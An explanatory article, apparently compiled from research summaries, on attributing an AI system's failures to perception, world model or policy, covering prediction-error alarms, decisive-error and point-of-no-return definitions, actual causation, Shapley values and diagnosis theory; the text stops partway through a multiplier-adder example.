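# Attributing a detected anomaly to perception, world model or policy

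## Detecting that something is wrong and finding the part at fault

Fault attribution means finding which part of a system caused a detected anomaly. An anomaly is any departure from expected behaviour that a monitor, a test or a person has flagged. Engineers have long done this for industrial machinery and multiprocessor computers, mostly calling it fault isolation or fault identification. In an AI system that perceives and acts on its surroundings, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a software agent, the candidates are usually perception, the world model and the policy. Perception reads the input, the world model represents the situation and predicts what each action would lead to, and the policy chooses the action.

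A delivery robot might drive into a closed glass door for several reasons. The glass may not have shown up in the camera image, so the robot did not detect the door. The robot may have detected the door but predicted that it would slide open, as the other doors on its route do. Or it may have detected the door, predicted the collision correctly and driven on, perhaps because its training had penalised late deliveries more heavily than collisions. In each case the bumper switch closes, the wheels stall and an operator gets an alert, so the crashes look alike from outside.

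### Three components and their borders

The observation $x_t$ at time $t$ consists of the camera image, the laser range readings and the wheel speeds. Perception turns $x_t$ into a description of what is there, such as "closed glass door, two metres ahead". The world model combines that description with its previous estimate to produce $s_t$, an estimate of the current state. It also predicts the result $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ of any action under consideration. The policy then selects the action $a_t$ that the robot carries out. The policy includes any planner and the planner's goals.

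The robot that did not see the door has a wrong description and therefore a wrong $s_t$. The robot that expected the door to open has a correct $s_t$ but a wrong prediction $\hat{s}_{t+1}$. The robot that predicted the crash and drove on has a correct $s_t$ and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, and only its action $a_t$ is bad.

The robot cannot check $s_t$ against the truth. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) use the standard formalism for this situation, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden true state produces observations and the agent must act on those alone.

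The boundaries between components are partly a matter of convention. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) summarises a proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that makes memory a separate module beside perception, world model and actor, whereas the division above includes memory in the world model. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) counts the velocities of pedestrians and the car's own location among the outputs of perception. A single camera image contains no velocity, so on the division above a wrong velocity would usually be an error of the world model. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the policy as the part that translates from observation to action, which taken literally includes everything in between. Goals could also be separated from the policy. That would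 matter for the robot that drove on, since a planner that plans correctly for a badly chosen goal is not itself defective.

Two teams can agree on every fact about a crash and still attribute it to different components. This is acceptable if each team first states how it divides the system into components.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Attribution needs only a narrower reading, in which the fault is a defect in a component, the error is the wrong output it produces, and the failure is the bad outcome of the whole system. If a robot fails to detect a glass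 door and hits it, the collision is the failure and the description "clear corridor" is the error. The fault might lie in a detector whose training images included no glass doors.

A fault can lie dormant, as this one would for months on routes without glass. Many errors also never cause a failure. A robot that overlooks a glass door but turns left before reaching it has made an error without failing, so finding an error in the log is not enough to identify the cause of a crash. The error must also be decisive, meaning that correcting it alone would have turned the failure into a success. One way to check is oracle replacement, in which the investigator replaces one component's output with the correct output and sees whether the robot still crashes.

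A fault is "adjudged or hypothesized" because someone has to infer it and decide how far back to trace the cause. Avižienis and colleagues allow faults both inside and outside the system, and add that an external fault can do harm only where the system has a vulnerability to it. If low sun on the glass blinded the camera, "the sun caused it" and "the detector caused it" may both be true. Attributing the failure to a component identifies the vulnerability. Avižienis and colleagues also count as failures cases where a system met its specification but the specification was inadequate, which may well be the right verdict on a robot whose instructions put punctuality first.

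Antonante and colleagues define fault detection as detecting that a fault is present in the system, and fault identification as inferring which components are faulty. They study the perception system of a self-driving car, which they treat as a network of modules and outputs. Software can test the outputs directly, for example by comparing the obstacles reported by the camera module with those reported by the laser module, but engineers can rarely measure whether a module itself is faulty. If the two modules disagree about an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong, which is enough to detect a fault. Identifying which one is wrong takes further evidence. Engineers call a system diagnosable when the available tests are enough to tell its possible faults apart.

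### Prediction error as an alarm

Experiments with an algorithm called DreamerV3 show how far apart the two tasks can lie. DreamerV3 is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial from rewards. It trains a world model and a policy together, and the policy practises mostly on sequences that the world model generates, which saves a great deal of real interaction. After training, developers usually discard the world model's forecasts, and the policy acts on the state estimate alone. Domberg and Schildbach, two roboticists at the University of Lübeck, kept the forecasts running. At every step the world model predicted the next 16 observations, and once those steps had passed they computed the average gap between prediction and measurement:

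$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|, \qquad n = 16.$$

Here $\hat{x}_{t+i}$ is the predicted observation. A second error does the same for predicted and received reward. Engineers call such gaps residuals.

In one simulated task, a two-legged figure had learned to walk, and after 500 steps the experimenters abruptly raised gravity by half. The figure dropped to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to get up. The observation error, which had stayed at or below 2, rose with each fall. In another task, a robot arm was holding a ball at a target when the experimenters tripled the gear ratio of its elbow joint to imitate a damaged actuator. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. The experimenters also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick in mid-flight, and the error peaked then too.

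The method mostly worked as an alarm, but a single fixed threshold would either have raised a false alarm or missed the damage. The averaged error peaked at around 1.5 when the healthy arm picked up the ball, which was higher than the level later caused by the damaged elbow. Some other changes were lost in the noise of the average even though individual variables reacted to them. A sequel, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), describes the same problem in a model car with socks put on its rear wheels to make them slip. The car occasionally spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged error barely changed. Only the error in predicting the car's angular velocity showed a clear peak.

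Even a clear peak in the error does not identify its cause. The error is the difference between a prediction and a measurement, so it grows when either is wrong. A failing sensor makes the measurement wrong. If the world or the robot's body has changed, the measurement is correct but the prediction is out of date. The error can also grow when nothing has changed but the robot has entered a situation that its world model never learned to predict.

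The 2025 study contains more than one of these causes. In a simulated moon landing, Domberg and Schildbach pushed the spacecraft sideways with an outside force, and the predicted images diverged from the real ones. A few images later, the craft vanished from the predictions because of a limit in the world model, which could not represent a craft that had drifted so far to the right. When the two moved their quadcopter agent from simulation to the real machine, the prediction errors revealed flipped coordinate frames, delayed sensor readings, mismatched control outputs and a climb rate lower than the simulated one. They diagnosed these problems quickly, but they relied on knowledge of the drone that the prediction errors did not contain. They conclude that the method "can only detect abnormal situations, not interpret their meaning".

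The pattern of errors across variables helps somewhat to locate the fault within the body. The change in gravity produced small errors in many variables, whereas the altered elbow produced a large error in the elbow's rotational velocity, with knock-on disturbances in the ball and the fingertip sensors. But the pattern does not obviously distinguish a damaged elbow from a faulty elbow sensor, since either could concentrate the error on the same variable.

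The difficulty is worse for the policy, because a fault there may not raise the residual at all. A robot that predicts the collision and then collides has made an accurate forecast, so its residual stays small even as it hits the glass. For the robot that missed the door, the residual also stays small until contact, since the corridor behind the glass looks as predicted. For the robot that expected the door to open, the residual rises somewhat earlier, when the door stays shut. Domberg and Schildbach assume that a large prediction error marks situations that are also unfamiliar to the policy, because the world model and policy learned from the same data. That seems a fair reason for stopping when the error is high, but a low error doesn't rule out a policy fault, because a policy can choose badly in surroundings that the world model predicts accurately.

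### What depends on the answer

Attribution matters most obviously because it determines the repair. If the robot failed to see the glass door, it needs training images of glass doors or perhaps an ultrasonic sensor. If it saw the door but expected it to open, someone has to correct its stored record of that door or retrain its predictions about doors in general. If it predicted what would happen and drove on anyway, the developer must retrain its policy or change the goals behind it, and more images of glass would not help. Antonante and colleagues make the same point about whole fleets, where designers can use statistics on which component fails to decide where to put development effort.

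A robot in operation cannot wait for a developer to diagnose a fault, and the right emergency response also depends on the cause. Two research groups have built automatic responses based on DreamerV3's prediction errors, and the responses are nearly opposite. Zollicoffer and colleagues treat a surprising observation as a sign of a corrupted sensor. In a driving simulator, they disturbed the agent's inputs with glare, blocked views, jitter and delayed frames. They measured surprise as the divergence between the state estimate made with the new observation and the one predicted without it, and found that it grew with the intensity of the noise. An agent with several sensors uses the subset that produces the least surprise. An agent with a single sensor rejects any observation whose reconstruction error is five standard deviations above normal and relies on its own predictions until the input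 appears normal again. In the meantime, its policy can take a cautious action, such as pulling over. In a four-lane driving task, this approach scored higher than the competing methods under every type of noise.

In their 2026 study, Domberg and Schildbach treat a value three standard deviations from the running mean as a sign that the robot or its surroundings have changed. Their agent still assumes its sensor readings are correct and retrains both the world model and the policy, using only data recorded after the change. A simulated walker with a weakened joint could walk again in under 10,000 steps, about two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped occasionally.

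Each remedy suits its own cause and would probably do harm if applied to the other. On a floor that has become slippery, an agent that discards surprising measurements throws away the readings that show it is sliding. An agent that retrains itself in low sun starts to learn glare as a feature of corridors, with no older data in the training set to counteract this. Neither remedy would do much for the robot that predicted the collision and drove on, because its predictions came true and no alarm went off. In that case, the safer fallback is to take the decision away from the policy, either with a simple braking rule or by handing control to a person.

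After an accident, attribution also affects who is held responsible. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a city bus braked sharply, and up to nine standing passengers fell and were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The municipal transport company said that the police must establish what happened. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that the head of operations at Starship Technologies, the robot's operator, blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for disorienting the sensors. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, gives a longer list of causes: night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and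 the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals.

This explanation attributes the failure to perception, and it comes from a party with a stake in the result. It may be correct, but the alignment of the signals fits another explanation about as well: the robot read the light's colour correctly but took a signal meant for cars to govern its own crossing. Under the division above, that is a mistake in the state estimate, and better night-time images would not fix it. A misread light also does not explain how the robot responded to the bus. If the robot failed to detect the bus, perception was at fault a second time. If it detected the bus and crossed because the light seemed to permit it, the policy was at least partly at fault.

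Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This works whichever component was at fault, but it protects only that junction. A detector that confuses advertisements with signals will do so wherever there are similar advertisements, and a policy that ignores oncoming traffic on green can cause a crash at any crossing in the city.

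## What it means for one component to have caused a failure

An investigator who blames perception for the crash at the glass door usually reasons that the robot would not have crashed if perception had reported the door and the world model and policy had responded to that report in their usual way.

The argument also needs the premise, rarely stated, that an error is a cause of a failure if correcting it would have prevented the failure. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In practice, people also use the test in reverse, to rule out any component whose correction would not have prevented the failure. This second inference doesn't follow from the premise and is much less reliable than the first.

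### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the argument into a formula. They study teams of language-model agents, in which several language models with different roles take turns at a task, but the formula carries over to the components of a robot. Let $\tau$ be the record of a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, and write $\tau^{(i,t)}$ for the run that results. The mistake is a decisive error if $\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1$, where

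$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr).$$

The product is 1 only when the original run failed and the corrected run succeeds. A run can contain several decisive errors. Zhang and colleagues treat the earliest one as the principal cause:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t.$$

Whether an error at step $t$ counts as decisive can depend on what happens after that step in the corrected run. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which, taken literally, repairs more than one mistake. Suppose the robot misreads a room number at step 1, with no effect on its route, and at step 9 drives into a glass door that its camera missed. If the investigator corrects only the room number, the robot still crashes, so the misreading was not decisive. If the investigator also makes every later action correct,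 the robot doesn't crash, and the misreading counts as the earliest decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the definition but let the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. That seems the better reading, because it tests the effect of a single correction.

Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to 184 failure logs from 127 agent systems, a dataset they call Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels. They judged what a correction would have done by reading the logs, without re-running the systems. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts looked for the most severe mistake, which was not necessarily the earliest.

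A successor dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids this guesswork. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders took successful runs, injected an error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. The decisive error is known in advance, since removing it restores the original success. The drawback is that each failure in the dataset can be fixed by a single repair, which isn't always true of natural failures.

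### The point of no return

A rival definition looks for the moment when the run could no longer be saved. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the failure step as

$$t^*=\min\{\,t : \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t}\oplus\mathcal{T}')=0 \text{ for every feasible continuation } \mathcal{T}'\,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, $\oplus$ joins a continuation to it, and $\Omega$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The responsible component is the one that acted at $t^*$. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) likewise looks for the first failure from which the system does not recover.

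The two definitions can attribute the same crash to different components. Suppose that at step 1, six metres from the glass door, the camera module reports a clear corridor. At step 2, four metres away, the laser picks up a faint echo. The policy has a rule to slow down whenever camera and laser disagree, but it stays at full speed, and after that the robot is too close to stop. Correcting either the camera's report at step 1 or the policy's choice at step 2 would have prevented the crash, so both errors are decisive. The earliest-error rule selects perception because the camera's error came first. The rival definition selects the policy because the crash became inevitable only at step 2.

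An engineer would start with the camera to make such situations less frequent, and with the policy to get a better safeguard.

Barke and colleagues describe a real case of the same kind, in which a team of agents had to find and read a research paper. At step 3, the web-browsing agent could not get at the documents. The coordinating agent recovered by handing the job to a file agent, which saved the paper under one path and then, at step 33, tried to open a file that did not exist. The Who&When label attributes the failure to step 3, while Barke and colleagues attribute it to step 33 and conclude that the older label does not account for the recovery. They are right if the question is which step the run could not recover from. But if the browsing agent had fetched the documents at step 3, the file agent might never have had the chance to make its mistake, so the older label may still be correct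 under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

Chen and colleagues also consider each agent's role when assigning blame. If one agent invents a fact and it gets past a verifier two steps later whose explicit job is to catch such inventions, they blame the verifier. This answers the objection that a later component should have absorbed the error, but it requires judging what each component was supposed to do. In the robot's case, blaming the policy is plausible because it had a rule about disagreeing sensors. Without that rule, step 2 would still be the point of no return, but it would be odd to call the policy defective for relying on the camera.

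The word "feasible" also needs a definition. If it covers anything the robot's motors could physically do, failure becomes inevitable very late, when even full braking is no longer enough. If it covers only what the robot would have done, and the robot is deterministic, only one continuation was ever possible, so the crash was inevitable from the first step, before any component had made a mistake. A useful definition has to include some actions the robot would not have taken and exclude some that its motors allow, and someone has to choose which.

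In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used a precise test to locate failures in simulated customer-service agents, whose success depends on the final state of a database. They replayed each failed run to find the earliest database change after which the correct sequence of actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such a change, with a share of about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks. In the remaining failures, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal.

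A robot that halts in front of an open door and never delivers its parcel has also failed, but success never became impossible during its run. The decisive-error definition still applies, because the investigator can replace the decision to stop and see whether the parcel arrives.

### Which output counts as correct

Both definitions of a decisive error assume that the investigator knows what the component should have done. This is easiest to know for perception, since a closed door is either there or not. The policy may have several good actions available, such as braking, waiting for someone to open the door, or taking another corridor. Some of these might save the run while others fail for unrelated reasons, so whether the policy's error was decisive can depend on which action the investigator substitutes.

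In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to a failure in 289 agent runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a correct strategy, such as whether an agent should search the web before writing code.

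Other teams report much better agreement. Barke and colleagues measured an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their annotators shared detailed guidelines, while In and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no guidance on what a good strategy looks like. Marking every contributing step also leaves more room for disagreement than picking one. The low figure therefore suggests that much of the agreement elsewhere comes from settling the standard of correctness beforehand, but it doesn't show that attribution is arbitrary. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement was somewhat higher on the responsible component (0.72 on a similar scale) than on the exact step (0.64).

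An action must also be judged by the information available to the component. Otherwise we would attribute almost every failure to the policy, because some other action would nearly always have avoided the crash. For example, stopping in the corridor would have kept a robot from hitting a glass door, even if nothing in the policy's input gave it a reason to stop.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) gives an example from a simulation of automated payment handling. A customer's payment went through, but the message confirming it was lost. The program kept checking, found no confirmation and passed the case on, which left the merchant \$28.00 worse off. An attribution method that could change only the program's own actions attributed the whole loss to its decision not to ship the goods at the first step. Shipping then would have been better, but the program had no evidence at that point that the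 money had arrived.

Sharma traces this mistake to the list of candidate causes. An investigator who can vary only the agent's decisions will blame every loss on a decision. Similarly, a robot's policy would be blamed for every failure if nobody could correct its perception or world model.

The opposite problem arises when the replacement is better than anything the component could have produced. Suppose the glass was so clean that no camera could have shown it. Replacing the camera module's output with the truth prevents the crash by giving the robot information it lacked, which another sensor might supply. This doesn't show that the module was badly made. *DeFA* (2026), a method for diagnosing language-model agents, checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at the step in question.

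### When several repairs work, or none works alone

Suppose the robot has an emergency brake that consults both the camera module, which is part of perception, and a stored map of the building, which is part of the world model. On the day of the crash, the camera missed the door and the map did not list it. The investigator's finding then depends on how the engineers wired the brake.

If either the map or the camera is enough to trigger the brake, the crash required errors in both. Both errors are decisive, because correcting either one would have prevented the crash. If we choose the earliest decisive error, we blame the map, because someone drew it months before the camera missed the door. But choosing the earliest only breaks the tie and adds no information about what caused the crash.

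Now suppose the engineers had set the brake to fire only when camera and map agree, to reduce false alarms. Either error is now enough to cause a crash. Correcting only the camera changes nothing because the map still lacks the door, and correcting only the map changes nothing because the camera still misses it. Neither error is decisive, but correcting both would have prevented the crash. Philosophers call this overdetermination. An investigator who runs the but-for test in reverse, one component at a time, would clear both components and identify no cause.

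Sharma compared two ways of finding the cause of a loss by planting known faults in 545 simulated payment cases. Repairing one message at a time identified the true cause in every case with a single harmful fault, and in every case where two faults did harm only together. It failed in all 70 cases where either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss identified the cause in every case, with an average of 2.3 re-runs per case.

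Overdetermination was uncommon in the simulator's ordinary cases. In 5.6% of the ordinary cases where lost or delayed messages cost money, every repair made on its own scored zero. These rates come from one simulator and simple deterministic programs, so a robot's rates could be quite different. But single repairs miss overdetermined causes in any system, as a matter of logic.

### Backup causes and joint causes

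Philosophers and computer scientists have studied these cases for decades under the name "actual causation", which concerns what caused one particular event, as opposed to general causal claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The best-known formal account, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, describes a situation using variables and equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the current version.

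On that version, a set of facts $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold. The facts and the outcome must both have occurred. There must be some alternative setting $\vec{x}'$, and some set of other variables $\vec{W}$ frozen at the values $\vec{w}$ they actually had, such that the change removes the outcome:

$$\varphi_{\vec{X}=\vec{x}',\;\vec{W}=\vec{w}}(\vec{u})=\text{false}.$$

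$\vec{u}$ stands for the background circumstances, and the subscript lists the values that the investigator sets by intervention. Finally, no smaller part of $\vec{X}$ may satisfy the same conditions. If the investigator freezes nothing and changes one variable, the definition reduces to the but-for test. Freezing variables allows the definition to handle backup causes.

In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a cause under the but-for test, which seems wrong. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Holding actual facts fixed cannot make the outcome depend on Billy's throw in the same way, so his throw was not a cause.

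A robot's failure can have a backup cause too. Suppose a robot crashes into a glass door because its camera missed the door, and its world model also contains the false assumption that all glass doors slide open. Repairing only one of these faults would not prevent the crash. If only the camera were repaired, the robot would detect the door, predict that it would open, and crash anyway. If only the world model were repaired, the camera would still miss the door. But the camera's error led to the crash, while the false assumption never produced a prediction about this door. If we correct the camera while holding fixed the fact that the world model made no wrong prediction, the robot stops. So the camera's error was an actual cause, and the false assumption was only a backup, like Billy's rock.

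Identifying the actual cause is a sensible way to explain what happened, but a poor guide to repairs. If a developer fixed only that cause, the robot would crash at the same door again.

The result is different for the brake that needs agreement, because both errors were active at once. Halpern's parallel is a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Under the 2015 definition, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. Earlier versions of the definition called each one a cause because they let the investigator suppose the other had not happened. If the fire needs both lightning and match, all versions call each a cause. The same is true of the two errors when either source can trigger the brake.

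Whether something counts as a cause depends on which variables the causal model contains. If a model of the bottle records only who threw and whether it broke, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. Similarly, a log that shows both of the robot's faults, but not whether the world model ever predicted an opening door, isn't enough to tell an idle backup from an active cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, and aims instead to show that his is useful.

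Halpern's definition of causation still has trouble with one of his own examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and the poisoning will make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison. Halpern addresses this by adding a notion of normality, which gives far-fetched alternatives less weight.

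Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that normality is not enough when agents act in sequence, because each action depends on what the agent has seen. For a robot, keeping the policy's action at full speed while changing perception's report to "door ahead" may describe something the robot would never do. Their own definition accounts for the information behind each action. In simulations of a card game, switching to it changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the method of calculation.

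A degree of responsibility turns these verdicts into numbers. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains, it depends on how many other things would have to change before a factor became critical. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is already critical and has degree 1. In one won 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each has degree 1/6. By the same reasoning, the camera and the map each have degree 1 if either can trigger the brake, and 1/2 if they must agree. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they can't serve as shares of the blame.

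### When the outcome is partly chance

So far, we have assumed that a correction either prevents the crash or doesn't. But many AI systems make random choices, which makes it harder to interpret the claim that a run "would have succeeded."

Suppose a badly trained policy brakes half the time when perception reports a door, and also half the time when it reports a clear corridor. In one run, perception reports a clear corridor when there is a door, the policy doesn't brake, and the robot crashes. Whether a correct report would have prevented the crash depends on how the policy decides when to brake. If it ignores reports and brakes at random, a correct report would have made no difference. If the random draws that make it drive on after a clear-corridor report are exactly the ones that make it brake after a door report, a correct report would have prevented the crash. Both mechanisms fit the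 observed frequencies. Triantafyllou and colleagues make the general point that a random system's probabilities alone may not determine what would have happened in one particular run.

A more modest question is how much a correction changes the probability of failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates this for language-model agents by repeatedly returning to a step, having the same model decide again, and letting the run continue. Redoing an early step also means redoing every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter because the later step that does matter is also redone. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which deciding again still has a clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. This is close to a statistical version of Chen and colleagues' point of no return.

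But repeating a component's step can miss errors that correcting its output might reveal. A camera module that never detects clean glass will miss the door on every attempt, so repeating its step does not change the outcome, even though supplying the correct output might prevent the crash every time. Repetition finds only the errors that a component makes some of the time.

### Dividing the credit among components

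Suppose engineers test the delivery robot in a simulator on a large set of difficult routes. They can repair any combination of components by supplying the correct outputs, and they estimate the robot's probability of success for each combination. All the figures are invented.

| Components repaired | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Perception | 0.5 |
| World model | 0.1 |
| Policy | 0.1 |
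| Perception and world model | 0.9 |
| Perception and policy | 0.5 |
| World model and policy | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.9 |

Repairing perception alone raises success from 0.1 to 0.5, so single repairs attribute 0.4 to perception and nothing to the other two components. But repairing all three raises success by 0.8. Single repairs leave half of that gain unattributed because repairing the world model helps only once perception's output is correct.

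The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides up the whole gain. Imagine repairing the components one after another and noting how much each adds when its turn comes. A component's Shapley value is the average of these additions over all possible orders. For $n$ components, with $v(S)$ the probability of success when the set $S$ is repaired, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

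Three components can be ordered in six ways. Perception adds 0.4 in the three orders where it comes before the world model and 0.8 in the three where it comes after, for an average of 0.6. The world model adds 0.4 when it comes after perception and nothing when it comes before, for an average of 0.2. The policy never adds anything. The three averages sum to 0.8, the full gain.

The different numbers answer different questions:

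| Question | Perception | World model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does success rise if we repair only this component? | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| How much does it rise if we repair this one after the other two? | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| What is this component's share of the total gain, averaged over all orders of repair? | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

A team that can make only one repair should choose perception, as the top row shows. Once perception is repaired, repairing the world model adds another 0.4 (middle row). The Shapley values don't predict the result of any repair. The world model's Shapley value is 0.2, but repairing it adds either 0 or 0.4, depending on which repairs came before. Shapley values are useful for dividing up things such as costs or responsibility after a failure, when there is no reason to prefer one order of repair over another.

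Suppose each route has a fixed outcome for each combination of repairs, and no repair ever turns a success into a failure. These averages then imply that out of 100 routes, 10 succeed without repairs, 40 need only perception repaired, 40 need both perception and the world model repaired, and 10 fail whatever is repaired. The Shapley value assigns perception all the credit for the first group of 40 and splits the credit for the second group equally between the two components, which gives 0.6 for perception and 0.2 for the world model.

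That equal split could be wrong on the Halpern–Pearl account. If the world model's false belief was only an idle backup on those 40 routes, perception was the actual cause of all 80 crashes and the world model caused none. If both errors were active at once, as with the brake that needs agreement, each was part of the cause. The table of success rates is the same in both cases, so the engineers need to know what the world model predicted in each run to tell which case occurred.

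The policy's Shapley value of zero means that correcting the policy did not help on these routes, whichever other components the engineers repaired. The policy might still fail on other routes, or have failed on these without doing harm. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes that a Shapley value can also be negative, if a component lowers the performance of the whole.

The full table doubles in size with each added component, so filling it in soon takes many re-runs. In Sharma's simulation, computing Shapley values took 280.1 re-runs per case, over a hundred times as many as finding the smallest sufficient repair. The smallest repair is the better choice when the only goal is to decide what to fix. In the robot's case, that means repairing perception and the world model, which together reach 0.9.

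Two investigators can also compute Shapley values for the same system and get different answers, because the formula doesn't define what including a component means. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that when agents depend on one another's messages, a list of which agents to keep or remove doesn't fully specify what the attribution measures. In the robot's table, including a component means giving it the correct output. Shah instead keeps some steps as the agent actually performed them and has the model decide the others again. His method would give a value of zero to a camera module that can never detect clean glass, while the robot's table could rank that module highest.

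## When the evidence is enough to single out a component

After a robot crashes in a real corridor, engineers often cannot repeat the run with one component corrected. They have only a log and the results of the checks the robot's software ran at the time. Those results may fit a fault in just one component, or fit faults in several components equally well. This depends mostly on which checks the system contains, so engineers can work out in advance which faults they could tell apart.

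### Fault signatures

Suppose a delivery robot measures its forward speed from the rotation of its wheels ($v_w$), the movement of the camera image ($v_c$) and successive laser scans ($v_l$). Subtracting these speeds in pairs gives three residuals, $r_1=v_w-v_c$, $r_2=v_w-v_l$ and $r_3=v_c-v_l$, which stay near zero while everything works. A broken wheel sensor disturbs $r_1$ and $r_2$ but not $r_3$. Engineers call this set of disturbed residuals the fault's signature, and they collect the signatures of different faults in a table.

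| Fault | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wheel sensor | × | × | |
| Wrong speed from camera | × | | × |
| Wrong speed from laser | | × | × |
| Slipping wheels | × | × | |

The broken wheel sensor and the slipping wheels produce the same signature in these residuals, so recording more of them won't help to distinguish the two faults. But the faults need different repairs. A broken sensor gives a wrong reading. When the wheels slip, the sensor measures their rotation correctly, but the robot's world model wrongly predicts that the turning wheels will move the robot forward. Distinguishing the faults requires another test, such as measuring the motor current, which should fall when the wheels lose their grip.

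It is also unclear what to conclude when a test does not go off. *Fault Isolation in Distributed Embedded Systems* (Biteus, 2007), a doctoral thesis on diagnosing faults in Scania trucks, gives an example with components A, B and C. Test 1 reacts to faults in A or B, test 2 to faults in B or C, and test 3 to faults in B only. Tests 1 and 2 go off, but test 3 does not. If a fault always set off every test that can react to it, B would have to be working, and A and C would both have to be faulty.

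Biteus reasons only from the alarms and doesn't treat a silent test as evidence that a part works. Vehicle makers typically set alarm thresholds high to avoid false alarms, so a test can easily miss a real fault. The alarms alone leave two explanations: B alone is faulty, or A and C both are. This approach narrows the search less, but it avoids ruling out a faulty part because an insensitive test missed the fault.

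### The smallest explanation

A signature table requires engineers to list in advance which faults set off which tests. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, needs only a description of how the system behaves when its components work. If an observation contradicts that description, at least one component must be behaving abnormally. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components $\Delta$ for which the following statements are consistent:

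$$\text{SD}\;\cup\;\text{OBS}\;\cup\;\{\neg \text{AB}(c) : c\notin\Delta\}.$$

SD is the system description, OBS is the set of observations, and $\neg\text{AB}(c)$ means that component $c$ is not abnormal. The contradiction disappears if we stop assuming that the components in $\Delta$ work. "Minimal" means that we can't remove any component from $\Delta$ without the contradiction returning. A minimal diagnosis can still have more components than another diagnosis, so both of Biteus's explanations count.

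*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) gives a standard example. Three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, should each output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. An engineer measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

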